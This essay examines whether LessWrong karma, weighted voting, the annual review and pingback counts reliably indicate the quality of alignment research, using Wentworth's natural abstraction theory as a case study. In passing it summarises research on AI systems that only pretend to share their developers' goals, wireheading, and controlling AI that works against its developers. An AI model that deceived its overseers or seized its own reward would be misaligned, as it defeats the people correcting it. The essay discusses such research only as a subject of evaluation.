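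Karma scores are also hard to compare across years. *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* discusses old EA Forum posts whose scores are low partly because fewer people were around to vote. Before late 2018, every vote there was worth one point, and the Forum team apparently never reweighted the old votes. Similar growth or rule changes on LessWrong would have the same effect, so a post's score is most informative when compared with the scores of posts on similar subjects from about the same time.

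### How well does karma track quality?

Nobody has an independent measure of quality to test karma against, so the available studies compare karma with other opinions. Most of these studies also look at other sites.

In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared EA Forum karma with the forum's Decade Review, in which users scored old posts from −9 to +9 for how valuable they had been. Young looked for the review's top 150 posts among the top 371 by karma, after adjusting karma for the forum's growth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47. Over half of the review's 150 posts were not among the 371.

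Young called this a passing grade for karma but warned that the analysis was rough. The correlation is hard to interpret because Young gave every post outside the karma list the same arbitrary rank of 1,000. More than half of the sample has that rank, so the correlation mainly reflects whether a post made the list, and a different arbitrary rank could have changed it. The sample also contains only posts that did well in the review, so it can't show how often posts that people later thought worthless had high karma.

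The count of missing posts is easier to use. A funder who had relied on the 371 highest scores would have missed most of the posts that the forum's users later rated most valuable. But this count still compares two votes by much the same community. If its members had shared a mistaken belief throughout, they would probably have favored posts that reflected it in both votes.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that once or twice a month he came across a fairly highly upvoted post whose reasoning was basically wrong, in ways the author could have noticed with the knowledge they already had. He listed examples from the EA Forum, graded by how clear they were, and some clear ones from LessWrong. A post's karma sometimes began to fall after he criticized it, which he took as a sign that voters had missed the flaw until somebody pointed it out.

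We can't calculate an error rate from Shah's list because he didn't report how many highly upvoted posts he had read and found sound. Other careful readers might also dispute some of his verdicts. But falling scores are good evidence that some earlier voters hadn't examined the argument closely. Shah didn't have time to write critical comments on every flawed post, so a post may have a high score only because no capable critic has replied.

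The best evidence on how early votes affect later ones comes from a randomised experiment that Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published in 2013. Working with a social news site, they gave some new comments a single artificial upvote, gave others an artificial downvote and left the rest alone. Because they assigned the votes at random, any later difference between the groups came from the added vote, not the comments' quality.

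An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them. The size of the herding effect varied by topic.

These were short comments on news stories, and readers of a long theoretical post might be less easily swayed. Herding could still happen on LessWrong, because voters can see the current score and the default strong upvote gives established authors a head start of several points. Users who stop upvoting once a post reaches the total they think it deserves would counteract herding, but nobody knows how common they are. When karma attracts more karma, it is an example of cumulative advantage, which also affects links and citations.

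When LessWrong's developers built the site's recommendation engine, early versions raised the click rate on posts by 20% to 30%, but they did so by recommending the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. The developers had hoped that votes would help separate good posts from merely tempting ones, but people voted on the tempting posts at least as much, and voting was rare overall. The team eventually forced the engine to show older and more varied posts, and judged the results partly by eye. This finding was informal and covered all kinds of posts, not only those on alignment, but the developers could see what readers clicked on, read and voted for.

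### Should some votes count for more?

Weighted voting is supposed to improve on a simple headcount by giving more weight to the votes of people whose writing the community has valued. One user recalled that it was also meant to keep large influxes of newcomers from overwhelming the site and its culture.

Czynski, a LessWrong user, attacked the system in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed"). Czynski's main worry is social proof, the tendency to believe something because other people appear to. Well-known writers already get extra credence for what they write. Weighted votes extend that credence to everything they upvote, because their votes push posts up the page, where everyone else sees them. Hiding the scores from oneself doesn't help much, since each user still assumes that everyone else can see them. Czynski argued that the likely result is a shared belief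 that the big names are right, which would be harmful even if they usually were. Proposed remedies ranged from sorting posts by unweighted votes to abolishing votes on comments.

A member of the LessWrong team replied that the site was in better shape than this. They said that new writers, including Wentworth, Turner and Hubinger, kept arriving, earning a reputation and shaping the culture. They saw very little internal politicking, and said of voting, "I don't want most people on the internet to have an equal vote here". They conceded that weighted karma is a strong bet that the existing culture is healthy, and that people do chase short-term rewards such as karma. The team had set up the annual review partly to offset that.

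The list of successful newcomers is weaker evidence than it looks, because writers whom the system discouraged would not be on it. Czynski offered little opposing evidence. One commenter asked for good posts by lesser-known users with strangely low scores, but no one in the thread provided such a list. Czynski mostly argued that the site's content was poor, including the winners of the annual review. Another commenter pointed out that this wouldn't show that weighted votes were to blame, since they might be keeping even worse posts off the front page.

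That commenter also pointed out that weighting helps if people with high karma tend to have better judgment, and harms if they have worse judgment or if their votes outweigh useful views from outside. Weighting could help on some subjects and harm on others. Experienced users may well be better at recognising a careless argument, but slower to see the merit of an approach that contradicts the one they built their reputations on.

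The user who believed they had first proposed weighted voting for LessWrong came to share part of Czynski's concern. They were embarrassed not to have foreseen the effect on social proof, which they called a big downside, though perhaps not big enough to outweigh the benefits. They said they would experiment with having no votes if they were starting a new forum.

Vote weights can decide whether an unpopular piece of theory has a positive or negative score. Suppose nine users give a post ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each, and three established users who think the whole approach is misguided give it strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. The post scores −6 although three-quarters of the voters upvoted it, and would score +6 if all votes counted equally. The three may be right, but a funder would want to know their reasons, which a downvote doesn't record.

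LessWrong could test how much vote weighting matters by recalculating old scores with every vote counted equally and comparing the two rankings of alignment posts. If the rankings were nearly the same, the dispute over weighting would matter little to funders. Otherwise, the posts that moved furthest would be worth rereading, starting with those that many ordinary voters had liked but a few voters with more heavily weighted votes had pushed down.

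## What does the LessWrong annual review add to karma?

LessWrong's annual review adds a later judgment and written reasons, which a karma score lacks. Users judge posts again at least a year after they appeared, voting with a limited number of points, and some write what they think of a post and why.

### How the review works

Each round usually opens in early December and covers the previous calendar year, so users began reviewing 2024's posts in December 2025. LessWrong's index page for the review compares it to peer review and says the delay gives hype time to fade and flaws time to surface. The EA Forum's team borrowed the process for its *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review*, and quoted as a reason for not waiting much longer that people can still remember after a year how an idea affected them.

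Raymond Arnold (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, describes three phases:

1. For two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs positive votes from two people to go further.
2. For the next four weeks, anyone can write reviews. A post needs at least one to reach the final vote.
3. For the last two weeks, users cast their final votes.

Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team, suggests a vote of 1 for a good post, 4 for one that was quite important and 9 for "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". Users can also vote against a post. A vote of strength n uses n(n+1)/2 points, so votes of 1, 4 and 9 use 1, 10 and 45 points. Each user has 500 points, enough for eleven votes of 9 or fifty votes of 4, and the site scales down the votes of anyone who exceeds that total. Strong karma votes don't use up points, so a user can give them all year without having to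 choose between posts.

Voters have to choose between posts only if they use up their 500-point budget. One user thought that most voters would never use it up, and that the few who read enough posts to do so would get extra influence.

The site then multiplies each ballot by the voter's strong-vote power. Until the 2022 round, users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as everyone else. In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), Arnold explains that he wanted to replace this cutoff with a gradual scale without giving high-karma users too much power, because he considers karma a messy indicator of judgment. Most long-term users now have a multiplier of 8 or 9, and a few have 14. A vote of 9 adds 90 points from a user with a multiplier of 10 and 27 from a user with a multiplier of 3.

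The review therefore relies on karma to decide whose opinion counts most. This may not affect the winners much. In an early round, the organisers compared established users' votes with everyone's and found no major differences near the top, although that comparison used the older weights.

The organisers have several aims. Arnold says the obvious one is to produce a list of the best posts, which helps readers keep up with important ideas, and another is to reward writing that lasts. He cares most about a side effect, that people spend two months arguing about how ideas fit together. Habryka's similar goals in *Vote in the LessWrong review!* (2024) were to give authors better long-term feedback and to create common knowledge of the site's best ideas. RobertM, who opened the 2024 round with *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), came closest to a funder's concern. He pointed out that experiments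 can't settle most of what LessWrong discusses, and wanted users to check whether the posts that had excited them still made sense.

### How many posts get through

LessWrong published the results of its 2024 Review in February 2026. The table compares them with the results for 2022 and 2023. The 2022 figures come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024). Percentages are shares of all posts from the year under review.

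| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 5,330 | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 579 (10.9%) | 662 (10.6%) | 671 (13.9%) |
| Reviewed | 168 (3.2%) | 209 (3.3%) | 196 (4.1%) |
| Top 50 | 50 (0.9%) | 50 (0.8%) | 50 (1.0%) |

For 2023 and 2024, the third row leaves out posts whose final total was zero or below. The 2022 nominations include posts with a single vote, and only 363 posts had the required two. The later nomination figures probably include single-vote posts too, since a user who checked during the 2023 discussion phase found only 392 posts still eligible.

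Nomination removes far more posts than the later stages do. In 2024, 86% of posts were eliminated because nobody nominated them. Of the nominated posts, 29% got a review and a positive total, and about a quarter of these reached the top 50. The proportions were similar in the other two years.

Voters almost never reject a post outright. In the 2023 ranking, 209 of the 214 entries had positive totals. When a post is missing from the results, it is usually because too few people remembered it or nobody reviewed it, so a funder shouldn't assume that the community examined the post and rejected it.

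Relatively few people take part in the review. For the 2024 round, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, and 135 of the voters (37%) cast at least six votes. The year before, 100 people wrote reviews and 408 voted, and 161 of the voters (39%) cast at least six.

The review results do solve one problem with karma, which is that it doesn't show how strongly each person voted. Arnold's 2023 results and the 2024 results both list the strength of each vote on a post, before the multiplier. A funder can see whether a post's score came from many mildly positive votes or a few 9s, and whether anybody voted against it.

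### Do the same posts win?

LessWrong can list a year's posts by karma, which allows a rough comparison with the review. Of the top 50 posts in the 2022 review, 31 were also among that year's 50 highest by karma. The overlap was 26 for 2023 and at least 19 for 2024. The karma lists use totals from 2025 or 2026, and a place in the review's top 50 brings a post new readers who can vote for it, so the overlap with karma at the time of publication was probably smaller.

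Karma is still a strong predictor of review results. About 38% of 2024's 50 highest-karma posts reached the review's top 50, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest. But a funder who had looked only at the 50 highest-karma posts would have missed most of the review's top 50. Joe Carlsmith's essay "On green" came first in the review, although 24 posts from 2024 had more karma. Carlsmith wrote five other posts in the top 50.

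Some of the posts that dropped out were never candidates for this kind of award. The three posts with the most karma in 2024 were a fundraising appeal for LessWrong, an April Fools' Day music album and a collection of OpenAI's emails, and none has a review.

"The Waluigi Effect" is harder to interpret. This post by Cleo Nardo, which proposed an explanation of why a chatbot trained to behave well can flip into doing the opposite, had the second-highest karma of 2023, with 643 points. Nobody reviewed it, so it could not enter the final vote. A commenter on RobertM's announcement suggested finding popular posts that people no longer endorse by taking the highly upvoted posts and removing the winners. That list would include "The Waluigi Effect", although the annual review produced no verdict on it. Readers may have decided that the theory was wrong, or nobody may have found the time to review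 it.

Several theoretical posts ranked much higher in the review than they did by karma. "Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques", a long assessment of the hypothesis behind Wentworth's first LTFF grant, came 14th in the review for 2023, though its 236 karma was too low for that year's karma top 50. Nate Soares's "Deep Deceptiveness" had 238 karma and came 22nd. Kosoy's 2023 summary of her research agenda and Diffractor's 2022 post on the mathematics of bargaining also reached the review's top 50 without being among the highest-karma posts of their years. Technical work seems to do better in the review than by karma, as the review's designers intended.

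An alignment post still competes with everything else on the site. In 2023, a guide to interior decorating finished twenty places above Kosoy's agenda. One voter in the 2022 round often felt unable to make an informed choice about AI posts because so many were very technical. The same voter worried that somebody could vote strategically, using their 500 points to give +1 to 250 posts on a subject they liked and −1 to 250 posts on one they didn't. A post's place among the alignment posts is therefore more useful to a funder than its place in the whole list.

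### What reviewers write

Arnold asks reviewers whether a post's claims are accurate, whether anyone could test part of it, and how it changed what they think or do. He wants specific answers. Voters learn little from "This post is great", but if a reviewer reports sending the post to seven people and explains what it helped them understand, a funder can follow that up.

The reviews vary widely in effort. Among those on the Alignment Forum for 2022, one reviewer reported spending about eight hours on an interpretability paper, half of it rereading. Another called theirs "basically a trivial review" and said they wrote it so that people could vote on the post. A third said concept extrapolation, the problem of how an AI system should extend human concepts to new situations, was one of the few newer alignment ideas they often referred to, but the post on it ranked 120th.

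The fullest disagreement concerns "Simulators", in which the pseudonymous writer janus argued that people should think of a model like GPT as a simulator. On this view, a model trained to predict text can produce many different characters but is not itself an agent with any of their goals. The post came fourth by karma and 15th in LessWrong's review for 2022. One reviewer wrote that its "core thesis is wrong" and that many people had drawn confident but mistaken conclusions from it. The reviewer cited Yudkowsky's later post "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators", which argues that predicting what a person will write is a different and often harder task than being that person. If so, a model may think very differently from the characters it produces.

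In a self-review, janus replied to critics in general that "Simulators" mostly gave people words for obvious and uncontroversial points. Readers who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it, janus wrote, though some had correctly guessed things janus believed. The post has 631 karma, but janus and the hostile reviewer both think many readers took the wrong thing from it, even though they disagree about what it claims. Yudkowsky's post ranked 36th in the following year's review, so LessWrong's lists of its best writing now include both "Simulators" and what one reviewer considered its refutation.

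Soares's "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things" came 27th for 2022 and also divided reviewers. Soares argued that advanced AI systems would not spare humans just because they reason well about cooperation. One reviewer found the arguments convincing and had sent them to many people. Another thought that Soares had made several correct points but had not refuted the main opposing argument, that a misaligned AI might still spend a tiny fraction of its resources, perhaps a millionth or a trillionth, on what living people want. This reviewer complained that the post switches halfway through to whether the AI would give up half the universe. A funder who knows little decision theory can still check a criticism like that by reading the post.

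Other reviews assess a theory's content separately from its popularity. "The shard theory of human values", which explains values as a collection of learned, context-dependent influences on behaviour, came 49th. One reviewer thought most of its claims were at least approximately true, but that it also showed the "pathologies" of the community. The reviewer attributed part of its success to reaching a critical mass of people who talked about it, voted for it and wrote further posts.

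For the 2024 round, the organisers singled out Kosoy's reviews, partly because she tended to cover posts that other reviewers didn't. A reviewer on the Alignment Forum, apparently Kosoy, calls a 2024 post by Alexander Turner "deeply confused". Turner had dismissed a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about wireheading, where an AI system takes control of its own reward signal. He thought it was nonsense because systems trained by reinforcement learning don't seek to maximise reward. The reviewer replies that Bostrom was discussing a system that keeps learning as it acts and maximises long-term consequences.

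Turner made the general argument earlier in "Reward is not the optimization target", which came fifth in the review for 2022. In what appears to be his own retrospective, he called it the most important post he wrote that year and hoped that more people would absorb its lesson. The 2024 criticism is of a later post and doesn't refute the first one. But a funder who knew only the first post's ranking would not know that a specialist in learning theory seems to reject one of the main applications of its idea.

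Kosoy's reviews also show how hard it is to find an independent judge. She reviewed a piece of her own work on infra-Bayesianism and someone else's post that developed the theory. She disclosed that her review of the second was "hardly impartial", because she had guided the writing and the post used her work. Reviews like these can help a reader understand the theory, but they don't give a funder an independent assessment of it.

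Authors sometimes criticize their own work. One of the 2024 winners on LessWrong is Max Harms's proposal to train AI systems only for corrigibility, meaning that the systems would help people correct them. According to the site's summary, Harms later found serious flaws in the proposal.

Since the 2023 round, LessWrong has displayed reviews with at least 10 karma next to the winning posts. A visitor who looks up the 2023 winner, a post on controlling AI systems that may be working against their developers, will also see Wentworth's case against that research. But voters decide which criticisms reach 10 karma, so an objection based on a sufficiently unpopular view may not be displayed.

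The rules also discourage some critics. A post needs one review to reach the final vote, and critical reviews count, so criticizing an unreviewed post may help it advance. One user proposed labelling critical reviews so that they would not count. Another wanted an "anti-review" to look for popular posts that had turned out to be false, because the existing process includes no attempt to falsify anything. In *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review*, Arnold judged that the leading posts needed more thorough evaluation than they were getting. He extended the discussion phase and asked for critical reviews in particular. At least one LessWrong user wrote one, advising against including the post they had read.

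### Would reviewers catch the errors?

In January 2023, the organisers considered building a separate review for alignment research. According to *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023), their call for trial reviews, many people had said they wanted one, including Rohin Shah, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and staff at Open Philanthropy. The organisers hesitated because people in the field agreed too little on the basics to share a standard of quality.

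Shah replied that he had often complained about alignment work that was confused or that stated points without arguing for them, but he didn't expect a review to help. Reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix these problems, which seemed unlikely to him. Shlegeris agreed. Shah also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a kind of work was worth doing, when he would find comments on the details more useful. He thought commenters on the two forums rarely engaged with details and typically didn't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

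Another participant answered that reviewers don't need to be better than authors, only to make different mistakes. Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss a third of the flaws in an argument. If their oversights are unrelated, they will both miss only a ninth of the flaws. If they learned to think about alignment in the same way, the share they both miss could be close to a third. Shah accepted that he had overstated his case, but still predicted that reviewers would not catch the errors.

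Arnold found the pessimism self-defeating, because Shah and Shlegeris presumably reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them and so could write good reviews themselves. He wasn't sure this would be worth their time. Shah said he had written several technical reviews in the previous six months, but doubted they were of much value to anyone but the authors. He gave other feedback privately, mostly on papers. Publishing it might take ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to readers with very different backgrounds. If other senior researchers do the same, some of the best-informed criticism of alignment work is never published, and a funder has to ask for it.

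They also disagreed about what the field could learn from a review. Arnold thought it would be useful to learn that the highest-ranked work was controversial. Shah said everybody already knew this, and that one would have to look within a single school of thought to find uncontroversial work. He did see some value in marking which technical claims people disputed, since researchers often accept a paper's claims and disagree only about whether they help with alignment.

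People reviewed the 2022 posts about a year later, and their reviews give both sides some support. The objection to Soares's post identifies a particular step in the argument, and Shah did not expect reviewers to do that often. The complaint about shard theory is partly about the community around it. Nobody seems to have counted how many reviews are of each kind, or how often a review led an author to correct a post.

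Arnold suggested that detailed reviews might be most useful soon after publication, and broader assessments a couple of years later. Shimi, Collman and Perret had experimented with early, detailed reviews in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*. They set out to review individual posts on the forum to learn what peer review for alignment might look like.

### Too late for most first grants

Results for 2022, 2023 and 2024 all came out in the first week or so of February, thirteen months after the end of the year under review. Among the 2024 winners, the results came out 25 months after a post Carlsmith published on 2 January 2024 and a little over 13 months after one Wentworth published on 26 December.

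If a researcher had started a one-year grant in January 2024 and published its main result in June, the review covering that work would have finished more than a year after the grant ended. The funder could use the review when deciding on a second or third renewal, but not the first. A first-time applicant will have review results to show only if they had been publishing on LessWrong for at least a year before applying, probably without pay.

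Nominations and reviews provide partial information sooner, from December onwards, and LessWrong has experimented with prediction markets on which posts will do well. A funder could see a market price in time for a renewal, but the price is a forecast of how LessWrong's users will vote, so it is less direct evidence of the research's quality than the vote itself.

The review of 2025's posts does not seem to have opened by 5 December 2026. Earlier rounds all began between 21 November and 5 December. If this one opens soon and keeps to the usual schedule, its results will arrive in February 2027.

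## What do links and follow-on posts show?

Researchers usually link to the posts they build on, so links look like better evidence than votes that a post helped someone do further work. LessWrong counts links automatically. A pingback is a link to a post from another post on the same site, although the list LessWrong shows under a post also includes links from comments and from the EA Forum. A post's total pingback karma is the combined score of everything that links to it. No software counts follow-on posts, which are later posts that do more than mention an earlier one.

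### The most-linked posts of 2022

Arnold had wanted for years to sort LessWrong's posts by pingbacks, partly to find good posts that had been overlooked, for the annual review. In December 2023 he queried the site's database and published *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, which lists the 100 posts from 2022 with the highest total pingback karma. Four of them show how far links and votes can diverge. The last column is calculated from Arnold's figures.

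| Post | Karma | Pingbacks | Total pingback karma | Pingbacks per 100 karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Simulators" | 612 | 127 | 7,699 | 21 |
| "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | 862 | 27 | 1,836 | 3 |
| "How likely is deceptive alignment?" | 101 | 47 | 2,907 | 47 |
| "Let's think about slowing down AI" | 522 | 17 | 1,273 | 3 |

Hubinger's "How likely is deceptive alignment?" argues that ordinary training could well produce a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals. It has less than an eighth of the karma of "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", Paul Christiano's response to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", but 20 more pingbacks. This is probably because people vote for posts they are glad to have read but link to posts when they need to refer to them. Someone writing about deceptive systems can link to Hubinger's argument instead of repeating it. Christiano's post covers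 dozens of points, and a reader could change their mind about several of them without having a reason to link to it.

A post with few links can still be influential. Katja Grace wrote "Let's think about slowing down AI" to persuade people that slowing down deserved serious thought, and if she succeeded, much of the effect would be in policy work that nobody posts on LessWrong. Age can't explain the sevenfold gap in links between her post and "Simulators". Hers was the newest of the four, but when Arnold counted, it had been out for about a year and "Simulators" for 15 months.

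The list is weaker evidence of how links and karma are related in general. It covers under 2% of the year's posts, and Arnold selected them by total pingback karma, so it leaves out popular posts that hardly anyone linked to and most careful work with a small readership. The last entries have totals of about 830, so a theorem that led to three excellent follow-on posts with 60 karma each would fall far short, with a total of 180.

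### Why a raw count misleads

Nine of the 100 entries belong to one series, "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety" by Steven Byrnes, and together have 203 pingbacks. The series has 15 posts, so each could get up to 14 pingbacks from the rest of the series alone. One author on the list joked that their posts would probably all drop off the list if Arnold excluded self-links.

Arnold offered to add a column without self-links, but thought that total pingback karma was fairly legitimate even with them included. He argued that if an author's follow-up work got a lot of karma, that is a useful signal about the original post. This is reasonable when the later work depends on the earlier one, as a second theorem may depend on a first. The argument is weaker for a series whose posts link to one another for navigation, because the same readers' approval then counts towards every post.

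Weighting links by karma also reintroduces the faults of karma. "It's Probably Not Lithium", a post about the causes of obesity, has 5 pingbacks worth 929 points, while "An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI" has 12 worth 831. A reader suggested something like PageRank, Google's original method, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a well-linked page. That would reduce the dependence on votes, but it would still count a refutation as an endorsement.

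Refutations can add a lot to a post's total pingback karma. "AGI Ruin" has the highest total on Arnold's list, and about 7% of it comes from a link in Christiano's response, much of which is a list of disagreements.

Other links are little more than courtesy. The 2023 critique of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has 58 incoming links on one list, including some from weekly digests, advertisements for a training programme, the announcement of a London office and a post about how long abstracts should be. Twelve of the 58 are duplicates from posts that their authors published on both LessWrong and the EA Forum.

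Older posts have had longer to collect links, and this is hard to correct for because the pingback lists give the date of the linking post, not the date of the link. Wentworth's progress report *The Plan* (2025) has incoming links from two posts dated May 2022, over three years before it, presumably because their author updated them later. Those two posts account for 148 of the 245 points of pingback karma on its list.

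### Sorting follow-on work

A funder can avoid most of these problems by opening the links and sorting them by what the later author did with the original.

| Kind | What the later author does | What it shows about the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Names the work in a survey, a reading list or an aside | Somebody knew of it |
| Explanation | Restates it for other readers | Somebody thought it worth understanding, and believed they had understood it |
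| Criticism | Looks for errors or missing steps | It was clear and important enough to attack. Whether it survived depends on the details |
| Extension | Adds a case, a definition or a theorem | Somebody staked their own time on it, though an extension can inherit its mistakes |
| Use in a new result | Relies on it to prove, predict or build something else | It did some work for another person, and others can check the new result separately |

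A funder should also ask who wrote the follow-on work. An extension by the author's collaborator is weaker evidence than one by someone who has no stake in the original and doesn't share its author's assumptions. This doesn't apply to criticism, because a counterexample is equally good whoever finds it.

One post can belong to several kinds. For example, a post that explains a proof line by line may also point out a missing step, since people who try to explain a proof this way are often the first to notice one.

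### Natural abstraction, 2021 to early 2023

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has a long enough record to sort this way. He introduced the project behind his 2021 LTFF grant in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) and split the hypothesis into three claims. First, a short summary captures everything about a physical system that matters far away, as a gear's angle captures everything about the gear that matters to the rest of the gearbox. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use every day. Third, many kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones. He considered the hypothesis mainly empirical, and planned to simulate physical systems, calculate their summaries, train models on the systems and check which summaries the models had learned.

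An early 2024 copy of the post lists 72 incoming links from posts and comments, of which 21 were written in 2021, 32 in 2022 and 19 in 2023. Someone counting at the end of 2022 would have concluded that the idea was spreading quickly.

Reading the links would have given a different impression from counting them. Of the ten with the most karma, four are Wentworth's own posts, three are surveys of the field or career guides, and two are copies of one post by Soares about why alignment plans miss the hard part of the problem. The remaining one is the 2023 critique. The eleventh is the LTFF's own report on the grant, so if the fund had counted links before renewing, it would have included its own earlier explanation for making the grant.

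Other people did produce follow-on work, but it received much less karma. One post from December 2021 explained the hypothesis and discussed possible evidence for it (37 points). A series that began in November 2022 tried to support it using computational neuroscience (34 points).

Meanwhile, Wentworth had changed the mathematics in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), which proposed a procedure for finding information that many parts of a system share. Applied to a spinning gear divided into small patches of metal, the procedure picks a patch at random, replaces its state with a guess based on all the other patches, and repeats this many times. Information about the jitter of individual atoms is soon lost, but the speed of rotation survives because any patch is enough to recover it. Wentworth sketched a proof that, given what survives, distant parts of the system carry no further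 information about each other.

He wrote that the first of his three claims was "now basically proven" if the proofs held up. He expected the proofs to contain subtle errors and hoped that a mathematician would clean them up.

On Arnold's list, this post has only 64 karma but 18 pingbacks worth 1,216 points, so it looks like the kind of hidden gem he was after. However, about a third of those points come from two links, one in the critique and one in Wentworth's own appeal for people who would explain technical research to others.

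### What the 2023 critique found

In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions*, which separated the agenda into nine smaller claims and gave full proofs of two of Wentworth's theorems. The first, the Telephone Theorem, concerns a chain of variables in which each affects only the next, as in the children's game of telephone. Far enough along the chain, the remaining information about the start stops shrinking and settles into a stable summary. The second gives conditions under which a large system's probability distribution takes a simple form. Both theorems held up, though some technical conditions in the second still needed clarifying.

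Wentworth told the critics that his proof sketch for the first theorem in the 2022 post was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. Another proof he had mentioned in a 2022 progress report had also failed, and he now thought there was an 80% chance that the statement it was meant to prove was wrong. He had called it basically proven that the summaries are short, or low-dimensional, but none of the theorems dealt with their dimension. The theorems also didn't show that different minds learn the same abstractions, which matters most for alignment.

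The critics also found a problem in the definitions. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. If you describe the system by the particles' positions, you can tell from either one which side both particles are on, so that information is redundant. If you instead use their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy disappears. What counts as a natural abstraction therefore seems to depend on the choice of variables, which the theory doesn't explain.

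Wentworth accepted much of this in the comments and said he had been overexcited when he made the "basically proven" claim. He disputed the point about variables, arguing that physical influences are local and that this gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. One of the critics was not convinced, since physicists happily describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass. Wentworth also defended his informal style. He thought it a mistake to make a theory rigorous before finding the right version, and said he was trying to reach the right answers quickly rather than produce a defensible proof.

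That is a fair account of how exploratory research works, but it makes links harder to interpret. By the time the critique appeared, about 60 posts and comments had linked to the project's introduction. The two theorems had been public for about a year and a half, and according to Chan, Lang and Jenner, nobody had fully formalised either. Nearly two years after the announcement, there had been no major experiment, although Wentworth had expected on three occasions in 2021 to run some soon. These gaps would not have lowered a link count. The critique raised it by linking to the posts it criticised, and readers gave the critique more than 200 karma.

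One of the three later reviewed the critique for LessWrong's annual review. The author stood by its content but doubted that it had been very useful, mainly because people now seemed to discuss natural abstractions much less. Possible reasons included Wentworth writing less about the subject, newer research directions drawing people away, and Wentworth no longer mentoring in the programme that had introduced many junior researchers to his ideas. The author also thought that many people might have quietly become more pessimistic. Only this last reason bears on whether the theory is right, and a falling link count would not show which reason was responsible.

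### From 2024 to 2026

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell meanwhile rebuilt the theory around what they call natural latents. They found a weakness in it themselves and described it in a June 2024 post. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that the theory's main guarantee can fail when two agents' predictions differ very slightly.

The main formal result came the next year. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

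- Mediation: given the variable, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example for two distant chunks of the gas. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in the other.

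If Alice's variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, hers can always be calculated from his, because Bob's variable has to capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, and that includes Alice's variable. The converse also holds. Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable can be calculated from each observation alone, since Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. Both results still hold if the conditions are slightly violated.

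This answers some of the 2023 complaints. The proofs are complete and no longer need infinite distances. But Alice and Bob still have to agree how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, which is the old problem of choosing variables. Natural latents also don't exist in every system, and the theorems don't show that real minds use them.

Around the same time, the pair published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). A hidden variable is nearly redundant across two observations if each contains nearly all the information about it. The paper claimed that if you replace the variable with a fresh guess based on just one of the observations, the guess is still nearly redundant, with an error at most nine times the original. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who were working on a project at the agent foundations group Dovetail, commented that they had a counterexample.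 They traced the failure to an approximation in the second step of the proof.

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests and dismissed them as rounding errors. After checking, they found examples in which the error grows without limit, and thought it more than 80% likely that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" in a large part of their theory. By the end of the month Lorell had proved a replacement in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The replacement uses a different measure of error, and Lorell wasn't sure it was the right one. The main theorems about Alice and Bob do not seem to depend on the broken result.

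This exchange is some of the best evidence in the record. Gillen and Harwood, who are outside the partnership, understood the mathematics well enough to find a mistake in it. The partners publicly confirmed the mistake and partly fixed it within weeks. But Gillen and Harwood's report doesn't count as a pingback, because it was a comment under the post. Lorell's repair presumably would count, though it is a self-link.

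Extensions by others are harder to assess. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that one to ten people work on the subject full time. It lists related theory by Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski, and Scott Garrabrant with several co-authors, including Lang. When Hubinger recommended Wentworth's 2021 grant, he reported praise from two researchers, Garrabrant and Demski. Their interest is real, but a funder who counted their opinion then should not treat that interest as new, independent support.

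Some follow-on work led nowhere or raised new doubts. *Contrapositive Natural Abstraction* announced a project to start from an overly general version of the hypothesis and narrow it until it was true, but its author later added a note that their focus had shifted substantially. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) grew out of conversations on an agent foundations fellowship that the LTFF also funded. Robert Adragna, another Dovetail fellow, pointed out that any collection of dogs may contain far too many natural latents, because every subset of the dogs has something in common and even twenty dogs have more than a million subsets.

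A funder would learn most from follow-on work in which an independent adopter uses an idea to produce a new result, but neither the lists of incoming links nor the survey contains a clear case. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on how to explain what happens inside neural networks, cites Wentworth's posts, but a citation may be only a mention.

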